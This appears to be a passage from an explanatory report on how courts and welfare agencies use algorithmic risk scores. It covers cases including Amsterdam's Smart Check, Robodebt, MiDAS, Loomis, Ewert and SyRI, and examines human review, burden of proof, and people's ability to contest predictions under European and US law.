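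The employment service planned to make AMAS compulsory for its advisers from January 2021, but the data protection authority banned it first. A lower court lifted the ban because advisers made the final decision. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), overturned that ruling two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment. It noted that banks also made the final decision on loans, yet the rule on automated decisions still covered SCHUFA's scores. Training and instructions might show that advisers did not rely only on AMAS, but AMAS could still have been decisive. The court sent the case back because nobody had established what else advisers considered or how much weight they gave it.

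In September 2025 the lower court ruled on the case again and found that the advisers' role was real. They had to interview each person before assessing her prospects, and they could see a detailed explanation of the score. They had to depart from the score when their own assessment differed, and the software could not overwrite their corrections. The employment service also tracked those corrections so it could step in if an adviser accepted every score.

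AMAS does well on information and fairly well on the burden of proof. The evidence on departures from its scores is thinner, because most of these findings concern what advisers were allowed or told to do. The service never made the system compulsory. Tracking corrections is a good way to catch an adviser who rubber-stamps scores, but a published correction rate would have been more convincing. The authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). That may not matter much, since the employment service had to delete the system's data years ago and The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* calls the project permanently dead.

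Poland is a clearer case of advice becoming the decision. Its job centers sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could ask for. According to HIIG, a German internet research institute, about 2% were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, and the rules made it difficult to change somebody's category. In a government evaluation cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of local job centers called the profiling useless in their daily work. Yet the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that staff changed fewer than one in 100 of the computer's results. The government eventually decided to scrap the system.

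### Choosing whom to investigate in the Netherlands

Dutch agencies have mostly used scores to select people for investigation. From 2017, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model with 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). The model was trained on earlier investigations to predict whether an investigator would find a problem with a person's benefits. It scored each of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and officials considered the scores when choosing whom to investigate.

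Some flagged people only had to send in documents. Others received home visits at which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes to see who lived there. Small errors led to reduced benefits, large repayment demands and, in some cases, loss of the benefit, according to Lighthouse Reports.

The score did not stop anyone's payment on its own, since an investigator still had to find something. But it helped decide who was investigated, and the people affected had no way to object. In 2021 outside auditors found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and that some of its data risked biased results. Rotterdam paused the model that year. Reporters later rebuilt it and found it inaccurate and discriminatory by ethnicity and gender, as Pulitzer Center recounts. The city told them it had never run code to test whether the model flagged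 vulnerable groups too often.

The Dutch tax administration's childcare benefit system did far more damage. It included a classifier that learned from past applications to predict which new ones were likely to be wrong, and officials then checked the applications with high scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no information about why a score was high. The system therefore fails the information test completely, because an official who sees only a high score can hardly conclude that it is wrong. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the administration had broken the law by using whether an applicant was Dutch as an indicator of risk.

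The burden of proof made this much worse, because for years the administration could reclaim a family's whole benefit if the parents could not document part of their costs. For example, a family might spend €12,000 on childcare, receive €10,000 in benefits and be unable to prove a €300 payment. A proportionate correction would be about €250, but the family could owe the full €10,000.

Nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, were wrongly accused of fraud over six years, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Investigators also pursued families for using a particular childminding agency, so this figure does not measure the classifier's error rate. A proportionate repayment rule would have protected all of these families, whereas a better classifier would only have flagged fewer innocent ones.

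### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam knew this history when it started work on Smart Check in 2019. The model predicted whether a welfare application was "investigation-worthy". It used 15 inputs, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff could see what had raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department.

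Amsterdam trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted that the training label was open to subjective interpretation. The model therefore partly predicted what caseworkers tended to find suspicious.

The first version flagged migrants much more often. Lighthouse Reports published error rates that show how much the gap depends on how it is measured.

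| First version of Smart Check | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of sound applications that it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the measure in the third row, because a larger share of their flags were mistakes, but it treated other applicants worse by the measures in the remaining rows. As in the COMPAS dispute, the measures conflict because the groups have different base rates. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data and 60% of the others counted as worth investigating. Amsterdam chose to equalize the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, so that no group bore more than its share of needless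 investigations.

The city did this by changing the weight of each past case in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those of people with Western nationalities and less to those of people with non-Western nationalities. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. The gap between the two groups nearly vanished, but the gap between full-time parents and other people, which the city was not trying to correct, got wider.

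Before using Smart Check on real cases, the city had experts reinvestigate applications from the previous year that the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. In 2023, it ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the revised model. Smart Check was meant to reduce the number of investigations and find more problems, but it led to more investigations, each about as likely to find a problem as before. It also now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others.

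Chance could account for some of the reversal. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, it would have wrongly flagged about 80 men and 98 women. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, chance would be a poor explanation.

The training data can explain the increase in investigations. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, but Amsterdam's caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. If 7% is the true rate among live cases, and the training cases differed only in that rate, a score of 0.56 means about a 9% chance that an application deserves investigation. The city's Participation Council, which represents people on welfare, estimated that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the same score would mean a chance of less than 4%.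 The city could have corrected for this by raising the score threshold for investigation.

Amsterdam insisted that Smart Check was only advice. *Researchworthiness*, the city's official description in the Algorithm Register, sets out a procedure in which one enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating, another investigated it, and someone in a different department made the final decision. Staff had training and instructions against trusting the model too much. On paper, this passes all the tests except departures, for which the city would have had to report how often the first employee rejected a flag. Pulitzer Center says a caseworker reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced that first screening entirely. In the city's earlier tests, the model had been about 20% more accurate than caseworkers.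 If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could not check whether that advantage had lasted by comparing the two on the same applications, and could only compare the model with the caseworkers' past record.

The alderman in charge stopped the pilot in November 2023. The project had cost about €535,000, less than three months of the savings the city had hoped for, so the money was worth risking. Stopping was also reasonable, since the model had found no more problems than people did. But the city went back to caseworkers, who by its own analysis also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often, and nobody has corrected for that bias. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias and has postponed it several times.

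### Robodebt and MiDAS

An agency can hand over a decision to software that makes no predictions. For this reason, Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) defines rule-based profiling separately. The two best-known disasters in benefits automation both involved rule-based systems.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began as a pilot in 2015, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but tax records gave income for longer periods, often a whole year, so the scheme divided the total evenly across the fortnights.

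Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and received benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Suppose also that benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. She earned nothing while on benefits, so she owes nothing. Averaging treats her as having earned A$500 every fortnight, which would have reduced her benefits by A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights, so it produces a false debt of A$2,600. The arithmetic is correct, but averaging works only for people with steady earnings, and few people moving in and out of work have them.

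The department wrote to people about the mismatch and asked them to confirm or correct it. If they did not reply, or could not find payslips that were sometimes years old, it used the average. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 such cases a year themselves, often asking employers for records. By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week. It could not have given each case the same attention at that speed, and the scheme depended on claimants doing the checking.

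In 2019 the government conceded in a court case that averaging alone had not proved a debt. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

Michigan's MiDAS system applied fraud rules to unemployment claims from October 2013. When its data conflicted with what a claimant had reported, it sent a questionnaire with a ten-day deadline, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. A claimant who didn't reply could be found to have committed fraud and face a penalty of up to four times the benefits. MiDAS also sometimes spread earnings evenly over a quarter, the same error as in Robodebt but on a smaller scale.

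The state's later reviews found that about 85% of 40,195 fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which a person had played some part. That is about 44,000 false findings in total, in line with the 40,000 that Pulitzer Center reports. The cases that reached a person may have been different to begin with, so the gap between the two error rates does not measure exactly how much people helped. Some human involvement was probably better than none, but it did not make the findings reliable.

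The burden of proof explains these failures better than the lack of human review does. In both systems, a mismatch in the data counted as proof unless the claimant rebutted it. People who had moved, were ill or had lost their papers were the least able to do so. A sophisticated model would have produced the same kind of injustice, perhaps at a lower rate, if a claimant's silence still counted against them.

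### Speeding up grants

The US Social Security Administration uses a score in the opposite direction. Its Quick Disability Determination model picks out new disability claims that are very likely to succeed and have medical evidence that is easy to get, according to the agency's Office of the Inspector General. The agency tried the model in the Boston region in 2006 and had extended it nationwide by February 2008. The model is learned and predicts the agency's own ruling, so it is an outcome predictor in everyday use.

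Most importantly, the model's score alone can neither grant nor deny a claim. An examiner must find that the medical evidence supports the claim before granting it, and a claim she cannot grant in full on the fast track returns to the ordinary process. A claimant whom the model wrongly selects is therefore no worse off than without the model, and nobody has to disprove a score. An examiner who trusts the score too much may pay someone who doesn't qualify, at public expense.

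| | The claim is sound | The claim is not sound |
|---|---|---|
| Model selects it for a fast grant | Claimant gets paid sooner | Examiner returns it to the ordinary process, or the agency overpays |
| Model does not select it | Claimant waits the usual time | No change |
| Model selects it for investigation | Claimant loses time and privacy, perhaps income | Agency finds the problem |
| Model does not select it | Claimant gets paid as usual | Agency overpays |

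Two equally accurate models can therefore do different amounts of harm. Suppose each selects 100 claims and is right about 95. The fast-track model's five mistakes take up some of an examiner's time, while the investigation model's mistakes subject five people who did nothing wrong to an investigation that may leave them unable to pay their rent.

Speeding up some grants can be unfair to other claimants. If an office decides five claims a day, moving 100 to the front of the line delays the others by up to 20 days, or less if the selected claims take less work, as they should. The people not selected are likely to include those who have thin medical records because they rarely see a doctor, however ill they are. They will not find out, because agencies do not notify people whose claims were not sped up. Where somebody lives may matter too. The SSA Office of the Inspector General later audited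 claims with similar scores that could be fast-tracked or not depending on which state office handled them.

A score may help to grant a benefit, but only a person who has checked the facts should be able to refuse, stop or reclaim one, because the errors in each case fall on different people. The agency should also absorb overpayments that the claimant did not cause. If it reclaims money that it granted too quickly, its mistake becomes the claimant's debt, as in Australia. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who opposed Smart Check, asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied. The errors of such a model would usually do no worse than send a letter to somebody who didn't need it.

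## The right to challenge a prediction

When a score is wrong, the person it describes is often the first to notice. *Contestability* is that person's practical ability to learn of, challenge and change a decision and the prediction behind it. It has six parts:

1. She must learn that somebody used a score in her case.
2. She must be able to see the inputs and how much each one counted.
3. She must be able to correct a wrong fact.
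4. She must be able to dispute the model's *validity*, meaning whether it predicts what it should for people like her.
5. She must be able to dispute its *relevance*, meaning whether even an accurate prediction should count in this decision.
6. She must be able to reach someone with the power to change the result, soon enough for the change to matter.

Most of the parts depend on earlier ones. Nobody can correct an input she has never seen.

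### A defendant with a published score

The 30-year-old man in the earlier example has no convictions, and all his PSA points come from another pending charge. Suppose the prosecutor dropped that charge a week before his new arrest, but the court's database still lists it as pending.

The defendant can learn his scores if his lawyer gets a copy of the report that goes to the judge. According to Imai and colleagues, that report lists the scores, the nine inputs, the events in his record that they are based on, and the recommendation. The lawyer sees the old charge on the list and shows the judge that it was dismissed. His scores fall from 2 and 3 to 1 and 1, the lowest on both scales.

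If the charge is still pending, he has to argue about the tool instead. His lawyer can question its validity by asking whether the county has ever tested the PSA on its own defendants, and can cite any results. She cannot run such a study herself before the hearing. She might also question the prediction's relevance by arguing that the pending charge came from a quarrel with a neighbor who has since moved away, or that a risk of arrest is no reason to doubt he will come to court. The judge can change the decision immediately. If the judge refuses, he can usually ask another judge to review it, but he may have to wait in jail.

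So the man can do all six things, but only if he has a lawyer, a copy of the report and a few minutes of the judge's attention. A published formula is much less useful to him where a judge decides by telephone, as in Kentucky.

### A defendant with a secret score

Eric Loomis knew about his COMPAS scores because they were in his presentence report. The report also listed 21 questions and answers about his record, which showed 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could check those answers, but he could not work out how much each one had counted because Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated the weights as a trade secret.

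The Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that this was enough for due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge, could check the answers, and could argue that other information showed the scores were wrong. The chance to make that argument was of little use, because Loomis could only say that he disagreed with the scores. If the PSA defendant shows that one input is false, anyone can calculate the corrected score.

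The secrecy also meant that no one in court, including the state's lawyers, could establish how COMPAS used sex. Loomis objected that the tool counted his sex against him. The state replied that it assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. The court decided that using sex was acceptable under either account because it made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the sentencing judge relied on his sex.

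On validity, Wisconsin had not yet tested COMPAS on its own population. Loomis's expert, David Thompson, testified that a sentencing judge didn't even know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The court did not order a study. It required every presentence report with COMPAS scores to warn judges about five things:

- The company keeps the weights secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
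- Some studies have asked whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- Nobody had validated it for Wisconsin.
- Its developer made it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

Loomis's report warned against using the scores to choose prison or to set a sentence's length, and the court also made that warning binding. A score may not be the deciding factor in judging whether someone can live safely under supervision, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

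These limits are sensible, but a defendant would find it hard to enforce them. Loomis's judge had cited the scores at sentencing, but he later said the sentence would have been the same without them, and the state supreme court concluded that he had given them little or no weight. Almost any judge could say the same. Even if she believed it, her account would prove little, since the federal judges who were swayed by a defendant's remorse never mentioned it. A warning label has a similar weakness, because a judge can't learn from it how much to doubt the scores. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article, argues that the ruling failed to protect due process. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

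### Decisions that nobody can answer

If the man with the outdated charge had his case decided by one of the Utah judges who work from the file alone, he could do none of the six things at that stage, even though every part of the formula is public. During the trial there, defendants did not know whether the judge had seen a PSA.

The usual defense is that many people go home sooner than if they had to wait for a hearing, and that a judge can change the bail later. That is a good reason to release people based on the file alone, but a much weaker reason to hold them, since people can lose their jobs after even three days in jail. A court could still release people quickly, and give everyone who stays in jail a prompt hearing and a copy of the PSA report with the bail order. It could also recheck each pending charge on the day of the decision, which would have caught this mistake without any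 argument.

Some litigants may never learn that a court used an AI tool in their case. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) describes how courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties are testing Learned Hand, which uses language models to write research memos and draft orders. Both courts' policies require a judge to disclose generative AI only if it wrote an entire document. A judge would not have to disclose an AI draft that she edited or an AI memo that persuaded her.

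Both courts refused to say whether the parties knew about the tests. The Los Angeles court says it tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided, but its contract, worth about $314,000, allows testing on live cases. The contract also allows the court to use the tool on requests to exclude evidence from criminal trials and on challenges to convictions. One Los Angeles judge worried that colleagues would have trouble moving past the software's first analysis. A litigant who doesn't know about that analysis can't respond to it. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias but has not published the results, so even a litigant who learned of the analysis would have little evidence for challenging it.

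The disclosure rule is too narrow. A judge need not disclose the use of a spelling checker, but should tell the parties about any AI output that proposes a result or analyzes the merits, and give them a copy. Parties don't normally see a clerk's memo, but AI output calls for more disclosure because the same software could make the same mistake in thousands of cases, while a clerk works for one judge.

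### Who has to show that a tool works

Individuals can rarely test a model, so it matters whether they must prove it wrong or its owner must show it is right. The leading ruling is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving two life sentences. The prison service used five tools to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending, and the results influenced his security level and chances of parole. Developers had built and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people.

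Canadian law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to make sure that the information it uses about a prisoner is accurate. The government argued that this covered only record-keeping. The majority disagreed and reasoned as follows:

1. A finding that somebody is likely to reoffend is information about that person.
2. The duty is to take reasonable steps, so a prisoner need not prove that the information is false. He may need to show some reason to doubt it.
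3. The service had known about such doubts for years, and research was feasible.
4. It did no research on these tools and kept using them, so it broke the law.

To keep using the tools, the service had to study whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Two judges dissented on this point. They thought that "information" meant facts such as age and criminal record, and that a prisoner should instead ask a court to review the particular decision made with the score.

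Requiring the prison service to test the tool is better than the approach in *Loomis*, because the service has the records needed for a study and the prisoner doesn't. The majority also noted that an inaccurate tool may underestimate risk, so testing protects the public too.

Ewert's constitutional claims failed because his own expert could not say whether the cultural bias was small enough to tolerate or profound. The court could only declare that the service had broken the law. According to *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), a plain-language summary by the Supreme Court of Canada's staff, he would still have to go back to court to challenge any particular decision. When he filed his first grievance in April 2000, the service replied that it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous offenders. It promised to get an outside opinion but never did, and closed the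 grievance five years later. Ewert eventually succeeded on the fourth part of contestability, but the sixth took 18 years and was still incomplete.

### Home care in Idaho and Arkansas

In two American cases, people who relied on home care sued over the formulas that had cut it. Idaho's health department set an annual budget for each adult with a developmental disability who received certain services through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The complaint, as quoted by Courthouse News, alleged that a secret method had cut some budgets by as much as 42% without explanation.

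In *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*, the federal court first held that the letters announcing the cuts did not give due process, because they did not explain the reductions and so left people unable to challenge them effectively. The case then became a class action on behalf of everybody in the program. The *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2016) lists three complaints: the method wrongly reduced some people's help, the notice was inadequate, and there was no fair hearing before a cut. The judge agreed that the department "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", as quoted in *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* by the ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group that represented the participants.

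The plaintiffs' win did not quickly produce a better formula. A settlement proposed a new budget tool, to be designed with an outside consultant and advice from participants, and the work was expected to take perhaps two years. In 2024, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the court appointed a special master, an outside official, to speed up the process.

In January 2016, Arkansas replaced its nurses' judgment with an algorithm that set how many hours of help about 8,800 elderly and disabled people got with tasks such as dressing and bathing. That year a federal judge ruled that the state had not given adequate notice of the change, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016), written by the plaintiffs' lawyers. Another group of recipients then sued in state court over how the state had adopted the algorithm. They claimed it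 had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The state's supreme court upheld a temporary order in their favor.

In May 2018 the trial judge barred the algorithm until the department adopted it as a proper public rule. A week later he repeated the order and told the department to explain why he should not hold it in contempt, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). The department could not go back to the old system because the federal Medicaid agency refused to let nurses allocate hours at their discretion, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

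The Arkansas rulings concerned notice and rule-making, not whether the algorithm got people's hours right, so the department could have adopted the same formula again through the proper procedure. However, The Verge reported in 2018 that a lawyer for the recipients discovered through the litigation that the software used to apply the formula had failed to account for diabetes and had coded cerebral palsy wrongly. A recipient could have checked every fact about herself without finding these errors, because they were in the calculation.

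### Two European rulings

SyRI was a Dutch government system that combined data from tax, benefits and other agencies to flag people for possible fraud investigations. Agencies used it mainly in poor neighborhoods. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, partly because it feared people would adjust their behavior to avoid being flagged. It also did not have to tell people that it had flagged them.

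In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim and that new technology could help. But it could not check how the model worked or whether it discriminated, and the law had too few safeguards to make up for that. The government did not appeal. The ruling left open whether a SyRI flag counted as an automated decision, and it did not forbid fraud models in general. Much like *Ewert*, it put the burden on the state to let somebody verify a model it wants to use on its citizens.

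Five years later, a case about a phone contract settled what kind of explanation EU law requires. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet then gave her information that made her credit look very good, which hardly explained the refusal. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used, and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people cannot read one. It may be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

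Suppose the firm wrote, "You would have passed if you had lived at your address for two years instead of one." If the one year was wrong, she could correct it. If it was right, she could argue that a recent move is a poor reason to refuse a €10 contract. This explanation covers the second part of contestability and helps with the third and fifth. It does little for the fourth, because it gives her no evidence on whether people who moved recently pay their bills less often.

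The Court also ruled that a firm that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The Court found that Austria's rule, which normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, was incompatible with EU law.

### The law on automated decisions in 2026

These rulings interpret particular laws, and each law applies in different circumstances.

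| Law | When it applies | What the person can demand |
|---|---|---|
| EU's GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A significant decision made solely by automated processing | An explanation, a human's involvement, a chance to respond and to contest the result |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, even if a person made it | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
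| UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, a human's involvement, a chance to respond and to contest the result |
| Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024 | A business's major decision in which high-risk AI was a substantial factor | Notice, reasons for a refusal, correction of data, and human review where feasible |
| Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial algorithms | A pretrial risk assessment | Access to the data and calculations behind it, with no trade-secret exception |

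Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The SCHUFA ruling extended it to scores on which lenders draw strongly, but it doesn't apply when a caseworker actually weighs a score alongside other factors. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to make it easier for companies to automate decisions needed for a contract, even if a person could have made them. Police and criminal courts come under a separate directive, which has a similar rule about automated decisions.

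Article 86 of the AI Act was meant to cover cases that Article 22 misses. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets or keeps benefits, systems that help judges research the facts and the law or apply the law to a case, and some tools that estimate the risk of reoffending. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. An agency must tell people when it uses one of these systems, and a public body must assess the effect on people's rights before using one.

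The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start for systems on this list, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2, 2027. The Act as passed also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems already in use into line. Somebody whose benefits stopped in 2026 because of an old fraud model may therefore get no help from the Act. Even after these dates, a simple table of points might not meet the Act's definition of AI. *Right to explanation*, an article on how Article 86 relates to the GDPR, offers advice that is sound under either law, which is to tell people which criteria mattered in their own case or what would have changed the result.

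Britain, by contrast, has loosened its limits on fully automated decisions. Its old rule, inherited from the EU, banned them with a few exceptions. Since February 2026, the 2025 Act has allowed most of them if the organization provides the safeguards in the table. The Act keeps a stricter rule for sensitive data such as health records, so a fully automated decision on a disability benefit remains hard to justify. When judging whether a person was meaningfully involved, the organization must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, so evidence from the four tests for benefits scoring could be relevant.

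The United States has no general federal law on challenging AI predictions. People mostly rely on due process, as in Idaho and Arkansas, and on state statutes. Colorado's 2024 law is the best known, but it is aimed at businesses and would help a rejected tenant more than a defendant. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026 while critics pressed for a narrower version, so it is safer to treat it as an example of what a state can require than as settled protection. Idaho's law is narrower and much stronger. A company that sells a pretrial tool there cannot use trade secrecy to keep a defendant from examining it. If Wisconsin had had such a rule for sentencing, Loomis and the state could have settled their dispute over how the risk tool used sex by reading its formula.

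### Citron's technological due process

*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the legal scholar Danielle Citron, explains why ordinary procedure works poorly for these systems. American law protects people against agencies in two main ways. An agency usually has to publish a draft and take comments when it makes a general rule, and it has to give notice and a chance to be heard when it decides one person's case. A computer system can bypass both protections, because programmers turn policy into code without public comment, and the code then decides individual cases without giving reasons.

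Citron's main example was Colorado's benefits system, where programmers had written more than 900 incorrect rules into the software. Claimants lost benefits under rules that no legislature or agency had adopted. Citron proposed that systems record the rules and facts behind every decision and that agencies publish and test their code. She also proposed that hearing officers learn about automation bias and explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. She argued that agencies should not automate decisions that call for discretion.

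The Arkansas case fits her account closely. The department's change to how it set everyone's hours was a rule, and the court stopped the change because the public had not had a proper chance to comment.

Cost is the main difficulty. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court told judges to weigh the person's interest, the chance that an extra safeguard would prevent a mistake, and the government's interest, including the expense. Suppose faulty software cuts a woman's care by $3,000 a year, and an expert would charge $20,000 to examine it. The fee isn't worth paying for her case alone, but it is if the same fault has cut care for 1,000 people, who together lose $3 million a year. Citron answers the cost objection by counting those other people, since a mistake in software repeats itself in a way that one official's lapse does not.

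Her remedies work best for systems like the one in Colorado, where a lawyer can find errors by comparing each coded rule with the statute. A predictive model is harder to check. If it gives two points for youth, a lawyer can't look up in a statute whether the right number is one or three. Publishing the code would let people see the weight, but somebody would still have to test the model against outcomes, which raises the problems of proxy labels and missing data. For predictions, then, her program also needs the duty to do research that the Canadian court imposed.

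### Gaming and trade secrets

Whether the Dutch government's fear of gaming is justified depends on the input. Defendants can hardly game the PSA, since they can't change their records. Some inputs change only if the person's situation does. If a tenant learns that arrears raise her risk score and pays them off, the score has done some good. The fear is justified for answers that nobody checks. Once defendants know that having friends with criminal records counts against them, fewer will mention such friends in an interview. A court would do better to drop those questions than to keep their scoring secret, since a dishonest defendant can probably guess which answers help him anyway.

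Fraud detection is the hardest case because disclosure can help people evade checks. If an agency announces that it investigates people with three or more addresses on file, a careful fraudster will register only two. But the agency can explain the flag to a claimant after the investigation has begun, disclose the full model to an independent auditor, and investigate some cases at random so that anyone may be checked. Amsterdam published the inputs of its Smart Check model, and the pilot failed for reasons other than disclosure.

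Companies that sell models say that without secrecy, competitors would copy their work and investment in better tools would fall. That may be true of credit scoring, where firms compete on accuracy, but it is less persuasive for criminal justice. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin cited a California study in which COMPAS's general reoffending scale scored 0.70 on an accuracy measure similar to AUC, and its violence scale scored lower. The PSA, which is free and public, scored 0.68 for new arrests or charges in New Mexico. The two studies covered different people and outcomes, so the comparison is rough, but a county that buys a secret tool is probably not getting much extra accuracy in return for the loss of openness.

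The European solution, in which a court sees the secret and decides what to pass on, is a reasonable compromise for private lenders. But a judge who reads a formula in private has nobody to point out what is wrong with it, so she could let the other side's expert examine it under a confidentiality order. For bail and sentencing, Idaho's outright rule is better because the state chooses the tool and can choose another if a company won't let defendants examine its model.

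### Errors that nobody appeals

Another objection is that rights to challenge a decision do little good because few people use them. People who lose benefits may be ill, afraid of the agency or unaware that they can appeal. If a software fault wrongly cuts 1,000 people's payments and the agency corrects only the 50 who appeal and win, the other 950 payments stay wrong.

This is a good argument against relying on appeals alone, but appeals are still useful. The first successful appeal reveals a fault that the agency can look for in every other file. A legislature could require the agency to make that search and to repay everyone affected without waiting for complaints. The class action in Idaho achieved something similar by letting a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the program.

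Unappealed errors also damage later predictions, because the agency records a refusal that nobody challenged as correct. Suppose an agency handles 1,000 claims in the north and 1,000 in the south, and 100 in each area are unsound. In each area, it refuses all the unsound claims and wrongly refuses 100 sound ones. The north has a free advice center, so 60 of the wrongly refused people there appeal, compared with 20 in the south, and every appeal succeeds.

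| What the developer uses as the label | "Unsound" claims, north | "Unsound" claims, south |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's first decision | 20% | 20% |
| The decision after any appeal | 14% | 18% |
| A fresh check of a random sample | 10% | 10% |

Using the results of appeals makes the records more accurate in both places. But it also makes the south look nearly 30% riskier than the north, when the only difference is the advice center. A model trained on those records would send more southern claims to investigators. If the investigators make mistakes at the same rate, more people in the south would be wrongly refused, most would not appeal, and retraining would make the south look even riskier.

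Dropping unchallenged refusals from the training data would only bring back the selective labels problem, so the agency needs the fresh check. Free advice in the south would also help by getting people their money back.

Corrections also have to reach the original records. The man whose charge the prosecutor dropped may persuade one judge to ignore it. But if nobody updates the database, the charge will add the same points to his score after his next arrest, and he will have to find and explain the dismissal again.
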